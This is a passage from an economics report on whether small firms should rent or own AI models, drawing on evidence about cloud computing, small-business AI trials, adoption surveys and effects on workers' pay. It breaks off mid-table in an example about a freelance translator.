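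OM Concepts points out that a firm can tolerate paying five times the usual price for a replacement during a one-week outage, but not permanently. A practice that normally spends $600 a month would pay roughly $560 extra for the week. By the same reasoning, a machine kept only for emergencies is poor insurance for most small firms, because 12 working days on a rented processor cost less than three days of owning the machine. A firm that can't send its data to an outside supplier has a better reason to buy a machine, since it would use it every day.

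## The earlier record of cloud computing

Small firms faced a similar choice between renting and owning when cloud computing arrived. Until the mid-2000s, firms that needed a lot of computing power usually had to buy servers. The cloud let them rent computing power in small amounts instead. Economists have since measured some of the results.

### Paying only while an experiment lasts

Suppose a start-up needs a server for an online service that has a one-in-four chance of success. It can buy one for $30,000 or rent the same capacity for $1,500 a month, and it will know after three months whether the service works. If a used server has no resale value, the costs are as follows.

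| Plan | Cost if the service fails | Cost if it succeeds | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at the start | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Rent for three years | $4,500 | $54,000 | $16,875 |
| Rent for three months, then buy | $4,500 | $34,500 | $12,000 |

If a service succeeds, renting for three years costs 80% more than buying. But renting turns a fixed cost into a variable one, which ends if the service is abandoned. Buying at the start is cheaper on average than renting throughout only if the chance of success is above about 52%.

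Amazon began renting storage and computing to outside developers in 2006. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compared start-ups in the sectors that benefited most, such as online retail and social networks, with those in other sectors, before and after the launch. In the sectors that benefited most, the first round of venture capital shrank by 20% on average. Start-ups that survived for at least three years raised as much in total as before, so the cloud seems to have postponed their large investments rather than removed them.

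Investors responded by making nearly twice as many first investments a year in these sectors, without a matching rise in follow-on funding. More of the start-ups failed, but those that raised a second round increased in value between rounds by nearly 20% more than similar start-ups elsewhere. Ewens and colleagues conclude that cheap experiments led investors to back more long shots. Few small businesses raise venture capital, though, and the study measured funding rather than productivity.

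### Young factories in the United States

Jin and McElheran (2025), in *Economies Before Scale*, used Census Bureau records on more than 26,000 American manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014. They compared spending on purchased IT services, which include cloud computing, with the value of the computers each plant owned. They estimated how each measure was related to a plant's sales, holding its staff, materials and other inputs constant, and to its risk of closing.

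The next table converts their estimates into the effect of doubling each kind of IT. "Young" plants are up to five years old.

| | Doubling purchased IT services | Doubling owned computers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of young plants | +0.5% | +0.8% |
| Sales of older plants | No measurable change | +0.8% |
| Young plants' risk of closing | −3.4% | +3.2% |
| Older plants' risk of closing | −2.2% | −7.0% |

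Owned computers made young plants more productive if they survived, but also made them more likely to close. Purchased services improved both productivity and survival, although the effect on young plants' survival is only marginally significant. Among young plants that were small for their industry, owned computers had negative returns.

The benefit seems to have come more from flexibility than from lower costs. Young plants gained most from purchased services in industries with high uncertainty, and older plants gained in those industries too. Jin and McElheran found no sign of larger gains among plants that were probably short of finance, although a cheaper service would have helped those plants most.

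These results fit the server example, but they don't isolate the cloud's effect, because purchased services also include training, advice and older kinds of outsourcing. The best evidence for the cloud's role is that young plants gained from purchased services only after 2009, about when cloud services became suitable for ordinary businesses.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Most of the study's methods imply that doubling purchased services raises a young plant's sales by 0.5% to 2%. One method, based on how many data-service companies operate nearby, implies a rise of 32%, which is hard to believe. The young plants also weren't very small, averaging 68 employees, and about 70% belonged to companies with more than one plant.

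### British firms near a telephone exchange

*Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, by DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, uses direct data on cloud use at 8,251 British firms for 2008, 2013 and 2015. Firms that were already growing may have been more likely to adopt the cloud, so comparing users with non-users could mislead. The study therefore used differences in access to fibre broadband, which made it practical to store and share data off site.

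Telephone exchanges received fibre at different times between 2009 and 2014, and connection speeds fell sharply with distance from the exchange. Firms close to an upgraded exchange were more likely to adopt the cloud. They are very unlikely to have chosen their locations to get fibre, because many exchanges were very old and the study excluded firms founded after the fibre programme was announced.

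Among firms no more than ten years old in 2008, cloud adoption raised employment by 14.3% a year and sales by 15.9% a year over seven years. At that rate, a firm would end up with about two and a half times as many employees as it would have had without the cloud. The average young firm had fewer than 20 employees, so the absolute numbers were small. Older firms didn't grow, though their sales per worker rose somewhat.

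These effects are probably larger than a typical firm could expect. The method measures the effect on firms that adopted the cloud because fibre arrived, and those firms may have had the most to gain. Fibre might also have helped young firms in other ways, but DeStefano and colleagues found little connection between fibre and online sales, IT training or several other uses of technology.

The shift from fixed to variable costs may not fully explain the growth. Cloud adoption was associated with a 42% fall in IT investment per employee across all firms, but with no significant fall among young firms, which were the ones that grew. Perhaps young firms used the cloud for computing they would never have bought. They were less likely than older firms to use the cloud (17% versus 24%).

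### The costs of leaving

The problems with renting became clearer in July 2025, when the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition in cloud services wasn't working well. Its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year.

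One obstacle to switching cloud companies was the egress fee, which a company charges for moving data out. Smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data paid the most relative to their total bills. Customers also had to rebuild software that relied on one cloud's features and retrain staff who knew only that cloud.

Software licences were another problem. Amazon and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for its software than customers paid to use the same software on Microsoft's cloud. A firm that depended on Microsoft's programs could therefore find other clouds more expensive, even if they charged the same for computing.

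Rules on egress fees are now much stricter. As adopted in 2023, the European Union's Data Act limits charges for switching cloud provider to the provider's own costs and bans them from 12 January 2027. Providers may still recover the cost of transfers for customers who use two clouds side by side. In September 2025, Microsoft cut its standard fee for such transfers in the EU and the UK to cost.

In Britain, the changes are voluntary. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out commitments by Amazon and Microsoft to give UK customers who switch at least 180 days to move their data out free of charge, even if they move only one service. The CMA accepted the commitments in March 2026 instead of opening the formal cloud investigations that its inquiry had recommended.

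Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching* that by October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped their switching fees and connected their data centres directly to rivals'. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority still considers it too difficult to manage logins across clouds and move systems between them. It plans another review in spring 2027 and may still open a full investigation.

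Licensing has changed less. The CMA has proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would allow the CMA to impose binding rules on the company. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

Abolishing egress fees makes switching cheaper, but a firm that would have to rebuild its software may still stay with its provider. The more important lesson for AI customers may be that the British decision came 19 years after Amazon launched its cloud, when many customers had already built their systems around one provider.

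### Dropbox's return to its own servers

A firm can also leave the cloud and buy its own servers once it knows what it needs. Dropbox, which stores files for its users, started in 2007 and kept those files on Amazon's machines until 2015, when it moved to its own servers to reduce its cost per unit of storage. Ewens and colleagues quote a Dropbox vice president explaining, "Nobody is running a cloud business as a charity." Dropbox reported in its 2018 share prospectus that the move saved about $75 million over two years.

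Dropbox followed the third plan in the server example, on a huge scale. Renting let the company find out whether people wanted its service before it bought the equipment to run it.

But Dropbox was far from typical. Storage was its product, so even a small saving per file added up across the business. It also had enough steady demand to keep its machines busy, and engineers who could run them. A bookkeeping practice has none of these advantages. Firms that save money by leaving the cloud also have more reason to publicise their results than firms that lose money by leaving.

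### Who kept the gains

The cloud helped young firms grow faster and may have helped them survive. None of the three studies measured how owners, workers and customers shared the gains. Employment growth shows that firms hired more people, but not that they paid them better. Sales at young British firms grew only slightly faster than employment, so most of the extra sales came from having more staff rather than from higher sales per worker.

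Some of the growth may also have come at competitors' expense. DeStefano and colleagues roughly estimate that cloud adoption following the fibre programme added about 4 percentage points to British job growth between 2008 and 2015, but they don't subtract any jobs that other firms lost as a result. Competitors could also rent the same services, so customers probably received part of the gain through lower prices or better products.

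Cloud companies also did well. The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, the return investors require for funding a business. The CMA didn't estimate how much customers were overpaying, but it illustrated the possible scale. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, so if prices were 5% higher than in a well-functioning market, they overpaid by £500 million.

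Even a high supplier margin may matter little to a firm with a small bill. The average young plant in Jin and McElheran's study spent about $20,000 a year on IT services and had sales of $30 million. If half of that spending were the suppliers' profit, it would amount to $10,000 a year. Their estimates imply that spending another $20,000 would raise sales by almost $150,000 with all other inputs unchanged. That seems implausibly high, but the extra sales would still exceed the extra spending if the real figure were a third as large. Dropbox had much more reason to care about Amazon's margin.

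### How closely AI resembles the cloud

Cloud customers had a better alternative to renting than many AI customers have now. A firm that disliked Amazon's prices could buy servers that did much the same job, but nobody can buy the weights of the best closed models. The cloud studies are therefore more relevant to deciding whether to pay a host to run an open-weight model or run it on one's own machine than to choosing between open and closed models.

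For basic computing, renting and the alternative had nearly the same value, so V_c − V_o in the price-ceiling formula was close to zero. Cloud companies still earned high returns because owning servers was expensive for small users and switching was difficult for almost everyone. Open-weight models that matched the best closed ones would therefore not guarantee low prices if customers found it hard to switch to them.

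So far, AI customers seem to move more easily than cloud customers. Most of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway moved a substantial part of their usage between models in a single month, whereas cloud customers rarely switch, though this comparison is rough. One practical reason for the difference is that a cloud company often stores a customer's databases and runs its software, while a request to an AI model can contain everything the model needs.

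This advantage shrinks if a supplier also holds the customer's fine-tuned model or an agent's stored memory of past work. A firm that runs an open-weight model on rented processors may also find it hard to switch cloud providers, as earlier cloud customers did, particularly if its documents are stored with its current provider. The CMA expects coding agents to cut some of the work of moving between clouds.

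AI prices and quality also change faster. The CMA found that some cloud prices had risen in recent years and others had fallen, while the average price businesses on Ramp paid for AI tokens dropped 41% in six months. Rapid change usually favours renting, because the owner of a machine bears the loss when something better or cheaper comes along. But an owner can replace an open-weight model with a newer one at little cost, so this risk applies mainly to the hardware.

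The best choice may change as a firm ages. The American plants' gains from purchased services faded by about age 11, while their gains from owned computers kept growing until age 18 to 20. Jin and McElheran attribute this to the knowledge and systems that firms gradually develop, which make owned equipment more useful. A small firm might similarly rent AI while it works out what to use it for, then run its own model once it has a steady task and a good set of labelled examples. It could reach that point much sooner than the plants did, because it can collect a useful set of examples in weeks.

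## Experiments and surveys in small firms

The choice between renting and owning AI matters to a small firm only if AI improves its results. Several studies have measured whether it does, and the best of them assigned firms to groups at random.

### An AI adviser in Kenya

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Nine in ten made a profit of between about $15 and $340 a month.

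Half the owners got free, unlimited use of an assistant on WhatsApp. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered most questions with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners got business guides, which had shown almost no effect in earlier research. The guides acted as a placebo, in case simply offering people help changed how they ran their businesses or answered surveys.

Over the next two months, the researchers asked about revenue and profit four times and combined the answers into an index. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on this index. The higher of their two main estimates was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much results vary between firms), with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Going by the percentages the paper gives for other effects, this interval runs from a loss of about 5% to a gain of about 13%. The trial therefore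 makes a very large average effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a useful one.

The average also combines different results for weaker and stronger businesses, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain.

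Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each, but they acted on different parts of it. When describing recent changes to their businesses, 39% of weaker owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising. The assistant raised that share by 12 percentage points. Stronger owners were more likely to pick suggestions that suited their particular business, such as a new detergent for a car wash or gaming accessories to rent out in an internet café.

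Some of what the weaker owners lost probably went to their customers. If a shop cuts its prices by 10% and sells the same quantity as before, its revenue falls by 10% and its customers save that amount.

A better model wouldn't necessarily close the gap between owners, because the same kind of advice helped some and hurt others. However, GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, and a newer one might collect more information about a business before suggesting a discount.

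### Showing start-ups where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial with 515 start-ups. All of them received technical training, API credits and access to leading models, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business practice. Because both groups had the same access to AI, the trial tested the value of knowing where to use it.

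The firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They also sought 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labour didn't change. A founder who needs less outside money can keep a larger share of the company, and so of any later profit.

The gains were largest in the top tenth of firms, so the revenue figure is a poor guide to how a typical firm did. Suppose nine firms out of ten earn $1,000 in both groups, and the tenth earns $10,000 in one group and $27,100 in the other. Average revenue is then 1.9 times as high in the second group, although nine firms in ten earn no more. The programme lasted only ten weeks, too short to show whether the growth continued or whether more of the firms survived.

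*The Mapping Problem*, a blog commentary on the paper, notes that neither founders with technical backgrounds nor firms that were already doing well gained more than others. This differs from the Kenyan result, possibly because the case studies gave founders some of the judgement that the Kenyan owners had to supply themselves.

### Chinese sellers who rent AI for $14 a month

*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also found a large gain, though without random assignment. The study used the records of a large Chinese shopping platform that built AI into the software its sellers use to run their stores. The AI writes product listings, edits pictures, suggests products and helps with customer service. It costs 99 yuan (about $14) a month after a free month.

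Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000), Barwick and colleagues compared those who adopted the AI with similar sellers who hadn't. They estimated that adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, and the smallest sellers gained the most in proportion to their size. Sellers who were about to expand may have been more likely to adopt, which would exaggerate the effect. A second method meant to address this gave similar results, but an effect this large still needs a randomised test.

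If the estimate is right, the platform's fee is a small part of the gain for all but the smallest sellers. A seller with monthly sales of 20,000 yuan would sell about 10,300 yuan more. If a tenth of that were profit before the fee, the seller would gain 1,030 yuan, and the fee would take just under 10% of it. At monthly sales of 2,000 yuan, the fee would take nearly all of the gain.

These sellers depend heavily on the platform, which supplies both their AI and their customers. The platform can see how much each seller gains, so it could later charge more. An open-weight model could replace part of the service, such as writing listings. But some of the benefit came from the platform's data on what customers everywhere were buying, which sellers can't download.

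*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reports randomised experiments with millions of users and products on an international shopping site. The site deployed the AI, not the individual sellers, so platform trials like this don't settle what a small firm would gain by choosing its own AI.

### More revenue, similar margins

American bank records show a much smaller gain. JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026) covers about 124,000 small businesses and compares those that began paying for AI regularly with those that only tried it. *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that regular users took in about $47,000 more in their first year, or 4% of the average firm's revenue of $1.2 million. Their expenses rose by about $31,000, and their profit margins hardly changed.

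The two estimates imply that owners kept about $16,000, a third of the extra revenue. This figure is rough because each estimate has a margin of error and some payments may go through accounts at other banks. Businesses that keep using AI may also be better run than those that stop, so the comparison can't prove that AI caused the growth.

Firms at least eight years old showed no significant gain in revenue at any point in the 18 months. In the last six months, firms four to seven years old were 7.3% ahead of the comparison group, and firms under four years old were 6.1% ahead. One of the report's authors suggested that older firms may have established processes that are harder to fit AI into, although the data can't be used to test this. The British cloud study also found that only younger firms grew.

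These results suggest that a firm's gain from AI depends on how much it has to work out for itself. The Chinese sellers got tools for specific tasks inside software they already used, and the smallest sellers did best. The Kenyan owners got open-ended advice, and only those who could tell good suggestions from bad ones seem to have benefited. For many small firms, the choice of tasks and tools may matter more than who holds the model weights.

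### How many competitors have AI

A firm can keep more of its gain from AI while its competitors don't use it, and most still don't. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026.

AI use rises with firm size. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, about 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249. Big Ideas for Small Business, a website for owners, reports a Census figure of under 20% for firms with four or fewer employees. The pattern was much the same in August, when Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* reported that roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

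Older Census figures aren't comparable with these. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), which also covers work such as marketing or bookkeeping. The new question doesn't distinguish firms that rent closed models from those that run open-weight models.

Firms that use AI tend to use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57% of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions. Firms that used AI made up 18% of all firms but employed 32% of workers.

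JPMorganChase's bank records give a similar overall figure. By the end of 2025, 17.7% of the small businesses in them were paying for AI, up from 5.2% in January 2023. Of the businesses founded in 2025, 6.5% paid for AI in their first month, compared with 1.2% of those founded in 2019.

### Whether customers end up with the gain

The studies so far mostly measure what AI is worth to a firm when few of its competitors have it. Once most competitors have it, customers may get most of the gain, as in the earlier example of ten bookkeeping practices. The evidence on whether this is happening is indirect and mixed.

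The Chinese sellers show little sign so far of losing their gains to price competition. Their orders rose by 47.0% and their sales by 51.6%, so the average order was worth about 3% more. Large price cuts are therefore unlikely, though smaller ones are possible if customers bought more per order. Barwick and colleagues also conclude that AI expanded the market instead of just moving sales from sellers without AI to sellers with it. But more new sellers entered the product categories where AI was likely to help most, and their competition may later reduce the gains.

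AI seems to encourage new firms elsewhere too. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compared local areas before and after the release of ChatGPT. Areas with more AI activity gained about eight extra small firms a quarter, while the number of new large firms fell. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's release also led to more new firms in the United States. If AI makes it cheaper to start a business, an established small firm can expect more competitors even if it uses AI well.

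The American bank records are consistent with firms competing through advertising rather than price. Firms that use AI regularly put a larger share of their card spending into software and digital marketing. If every firm in a trade buys more advertising to win the same customers, much of the gain goes to advertising companies, and prices needn't fall.

Large companies may be keeping more of the productivity gains from AI. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, compared 86 industries using accounts from listed American companies and online job advertisements. They measured the markup as sales relative to the cost of goods sold. Between 2019 and 2025, markups rose by about 4% more in industries where AI hiring grew by one standard deviation more.

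That suggests listed companies don't pass on the whole gain, but the markup measure is crude. If a company replaces staff who count as a cost of goods sold with software that counts as overhead, the measured markup rises even if profit doesn't. Listed companies are also far larger than the firms in the other studies.

The results for market share are more encouraging for small firms. From 2010 to 2018, industries that hired more AI staff became more concentrated in a few large companies, but from 2019 to 2025 there was almost no such link. In Firooz and colleagues' model, large companies gain market share until about 15% of firms use AI, after which smaller adopters start to regain some of it. AI use among American firms passed that level only recently, so the prediction is still largely untested.

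### What developers report about open models

None of these studies compares owning with renting. The nearest evidence is the developer survey behind Mozilla's report on open models. The research company SlashData ran it with Mozilla in May 2026, surveying 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. Mozilla has a clear interest in the result, since its announcement includes a section headed "Be owners, not renters".

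According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% of these developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them in a product or system in regular use, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

This 12-point gap almost disappears among small businesses. Among 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models was 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 employees and 73% at companies with more than 1,000. The rate for open models was between 53% and 57% at every company size. So small businesses that try open models seem about as likely to put them to use as those that try closed ones.

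SlashData argues that better tools for running open models would raise these rates, because large companies could have overcome a shortage of money or skills. That is plausible, but large companies may also find it easier to approve a closed model. Mozilla says closed suppliers provide security and privacy certifications as standard.

Among the 1,411 responses to the survey's question about problems, 27% named "High infrastructure or compute costs" and 12% reported no major challenges. Cost doesn't seem to drive developers away, since those who had stopped using open models named it about as often as those who continued. Those who had stopped were more likely to name operational problems. The published table covers only open models, so we can't tell from it whether developers who rent complain about cost as often.

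The survey is also limited as evidence about ownership. It sorts models by whether anyone can download the weights, so a developer who pays a host to run an open model counts as an open-model user. People who build AI into software are also much better equipped to run a model than a typical bookkeeping practice. Kulp quotes a researcher who sees most interest in open models among regulated businesses and those with enough AI traffic for costs to matter.

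### A trial of owning against renting

No published or registered trial appears to have assigned some firms to rent a closed model and others to run an open-weight one. In both the Kenyan and start-up trials, the firms used rented AI that someone else paid for. The trials therefore measured part of G, the gain before AI costs, while keeping F, the supplier's fee, close to zero.

Trials now under way won't fill this gap. Aristidou (2025), in *AI Adoption*, registered a British trial of ways to get small and medium-sized firms to use AI. It runs until 31 December 2026 and will measure revenue and employment. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* tests a training course and measures revenue and profit. Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026), in *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, assign people in Tanzania to a voice-based AI assistant,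 digital training, both or neither. A similar four-way design could compare owning with renting:

| Group | What the firm uses |
|---|---|
| Control | Whatever it would have used anyway |
| Renting | A leading closed model through an API |
| Hosted | An open-weight model from a host, with the option of moving to another |
| Local | The same open-weight model on the firm's own machine |

Comparing the second and third groups would show what a firm gains or loses by giving up the closed model, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of running the model in-house. All three AI groups would need the same software interface and training, so that only the model and where it ran differed. Every firm, including those in the control group, could receive the same grant and keep what it didn't spend, giving it a reason to care about fees and hardware costs.

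To find out how much of the gain competition passes on to customers, the researchers would also have to vary the share of firms in each town that got AI. For example, they could give it to one bookkeeping practice in five in some towns and four in five in others, then compare clients' bills. In the second year, they could add a surcharge to the fees of randomly chosen renting firms that had consented in advance, and record whether each firm paid it, switched or gave up AI. That would directly test the theories of outside options and hold-up.

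Judging by the precision of the Kenyan results, such a trial would need around 6,300 firms to reliably detect an average difference of about 4% between two groups, and more if the researchers assigned whole towns to each group. A fee of $600 a month is 0.6% of revenue for the average firm in JPMorganChase's data. Detecting a difference that small from revenue or profit alone would take about 280,000 firms, so the researchers would have to get F and H from invoices.

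A trial in a single trade would be cheaper. Bookkeeping practices, for example, do similar work for similar clients, so the hours they spend on each client probably vary much less than profits do across a mix of farms, restaurants and shops. The trial would still need to last about three years so that the renting firms go through a model retirement and the local group gets full use out of its machines.

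## Pay records and workplace studies: what reaches workers

Experiments in firms seldom measure W, the workers' share of a gain, but tax authorities and payroll companies have records of what people earn.

### Danish pay records

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) covers workers in 11 Danish occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered its survey in late 2024. The paper links their answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

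Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employers encouraged AI use, and 4% more if their employers didn't. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The study therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in non-users' pay from the change in users' pay. For example, if users' pay rose from $5,450 a month to $5,777 and non-users' pay rose from $5,000 to $5,300, users would still earn 9% more. But pay in both groups would have risen by 6%, so the estimated effect of AI would be zero.

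The Danish estimate was also about zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. 97.7% of users said AI hadn't changed their earnings.

The method could miss an effect that changed everyone's pay in an occupation, whether or not they used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt there was a large one, because the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of national earnings and 99.5% of non-users also reported no effect.

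The first version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, estimated how much of the gain reached pay. Users said they saved 2.8% of their working hours on average, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Workers who reported saving more time also reported slightly higher earnings because of AI, which implied a pass-through of 3% to 7%. With the time saving rounded to 3%, pay rises by between

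3% × 3% = 0.09% and 3% × 7% = 0.21%

For someone who earns $5,000 a month, the saved time is worth $150 at their normal wage, and $4.50 to $10.50 of that reaches their pay. The pass-through estimate relies on workers' own reports, because the change is too small to detect in the pay records. The records do rule out full pass-through, which would have raised pay by 3%.

Workers seem to get more from other kinds of productivity gain. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a Swedish study that estimated pass-through at 26% for a change in one worker's productivity and 10% for a change across the firm. At 26%, the worker in the example would get $39.

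The study can't show how much of the other $140 or so Danish employers kept. Among users, 85% put saved time into other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of those tasks existed only because of AI, and about 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the quality of its output or its compliance with rules. The saved time may have raised profits, reduced customers' bills or gone into this extra checking.

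Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. AI may have helped them into better-paid work, or people new to a job may find chatbots especially useful. AI can't account for all 12 points, because people often change occupation for higher pay anyway.

Almost all of this evidence is about rented AI. ChatGPT was the dominant chatbot, and most of the chatbots that employers described as their own were customised versions of existing ones, typically ChatGPT.

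### American studies of pay and hiring

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found that pay fell in the American occupations most exposed to AI. Exposure means the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses one. The study compared wages across 431 occupations in knowledge-intensive industries before and after ChatGPT's release.

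*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that the main change was in hiring rather than pay.

| | Danish study | Azar and colleagues | ADP payroll study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is compared | Users and non-users in the same occupation | More and less exposed occupations | Workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations |
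| Latest data | December 2024 | 2025 for official wage statistics | June 2026 |
| Pay | No average effect above 2% | 4.9% lower in highly exposed occupations | Little sign of adjustment in base pay |
| Employment | No effect above 2% at workplaces that encourage AI | No detectable change | 19% shortfall at ages 22 to 25 |

The 19% is a relative figure. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 0.89 times its original level, which is 19% below the 1.10 times it would have reached by growing as much as the others. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call the pattern descriptive, and the gap shrinks when they account for education.

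The Danish and American pay results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the American data are more recent. Also, if AI reduced everyone's pay in an occupation by 5%, a comparison of users and non-users would show no effect. Such a fall would hurt even workers who never use AI, before the later price rise that completes the "double harm" in pricing theory. But the steady Danish earnings share suggests that no such fall had happened in Denmark by the end of 2024.

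Azar and colleagues also found that workers in highly exposed occupations moved directly to another job much less often, by 2.8 percentage points a year, or 29% of the earlier average. Their decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay too. A common approximation in labour economics shows why this matters:

pay ÷ value of the worker's output = 2e/(1 + 2e)

Here e is the percentage fall in departures when the employer raises pay by 1%. At the study's average of 2.27, a worker who produces $100 earns about $82. If e fell to 1.5, the worker would earn $75. AI could therefore reduce pay by worsening workers' outside options, even if their employers never used it.

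By contrast, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in more exposed occupations, with little effect on unemployment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a study by Tucker that found hiring of young workers fell right after ChatGPT's release, though some of the decline may have started earlier. In Denmark, early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI adoption can explain at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs.

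So far, AI has hardly raised the pay of the people who use it, according to the Danish study, which is the best evidence on this question. Whether AI lowers pay across whole occupations is much less certain.

### Who gets paid for the best workers' methods

Some employees also supply the knowledge that makes an AI tool useful. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an assistant that gave more than 5,000 customer-support agents suggested replies to customers. With it, the agents solved about 15% more problems per hour on average. As *Verified, not generated* (2026) explains, the assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents and spread their practices to novices, who improved most. The best agents gained little, because the tool mostly suggested what they already did.

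Suppose one agent solves three problems an hour and nine colleagues solve two each. A tool trained on the best agent's conversations raises each colleague's rate to 2.4. Together, the colleagues solve 3.6 more problems an hour, which is more than the best agent solves alone. The best agent is still paid only for solving three, and that pay could fall if it includes a bonus for outperforming colleagues.

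Under American law, the employer usually owns what staff produce as part of their jobs. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) point out that this rule developed for finished products such as reports. It is less clearly suited to recordings of how someone works, which employers rarely collected when those recordings had little value. AI companies now often ask for recordings of a client's top performers.

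Workers may share less when they know AI can learn from their work. Cullen and her co-authors randomly showed some American workers a video explaining that AI could learn from records of their work, and showed others a similar video without that explanation. In the revised version of the experiment, which had 971 participants, the researchers offered a $10 bonus for permission to use past survey answers to train AI. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 41% of those who had seen the explanation refused, compared with 25% of the others.

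The participants earned money by answering surveys, so the offer concerned real work and money. But refusing $10 from a stranger is much easier than refusing an employer. Workers whose calls are recorded can't easily hide how they talk to customers, though they can avoid writing down what they know.

Experts can also sell their knowledge directly to companies that collect training data, and a Rutgers study examines this gig market. These experts at least get a fee, while an employee may receive only their ordinary wages.

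### Who keeps the saved time

An employee who uses the employer's AI tool has little control over the time it saves. The employer can see that the work takes less time and assign more work. In Denmark, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with AI policies, tools or training had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with about 8% at workplaces without them.

An employee who uses a personal tool can keep the saved time for as long as the employer doesn't notice. At Danish workplaces that neither encouraged AI nor supplied tools or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7% used one daily. Some managers must have known about this use. In Cullen and her co-authors' American sample, 60% had work-related information in a personal AI account, which also suggests a lot of use outside employers' systems.

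Employees can't ask for a raise based on a productivity gain they are hiding. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest this is one reason pass-through was lower when employers didn't encourage AI. Many workers also give up free time to get the gain. In *The Unproven Promise of AI*, a report by the job-search company ZipRecruiter, 47.5% said they were learning AI skills on their own time, entirely outside their employers' training. Someone who spends 20 hours learning and then saves an hour a week needs about five months to get those hours back, and longer if the employer fills some of the saved time with other work.

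None of these surveys tracked how long workers who hid their AI use kept the time they saved. The gain would presumably last until a manager noticed or until colleagues' faster work became the new standard. Danish pay hadn't adjusted after two years, even for people who adopted chatbots in the first year.

Freelancers who sell finished work can keep more of the productivity gains at first, but their market can change within months. Suppose a translator does 15 jobs a month at $400 each, and AI cuts the time per job from ten hours to six.

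| | Jobs | Hours worked | Monthly income | Income per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 15 | 150 | $6,000 | $40 |
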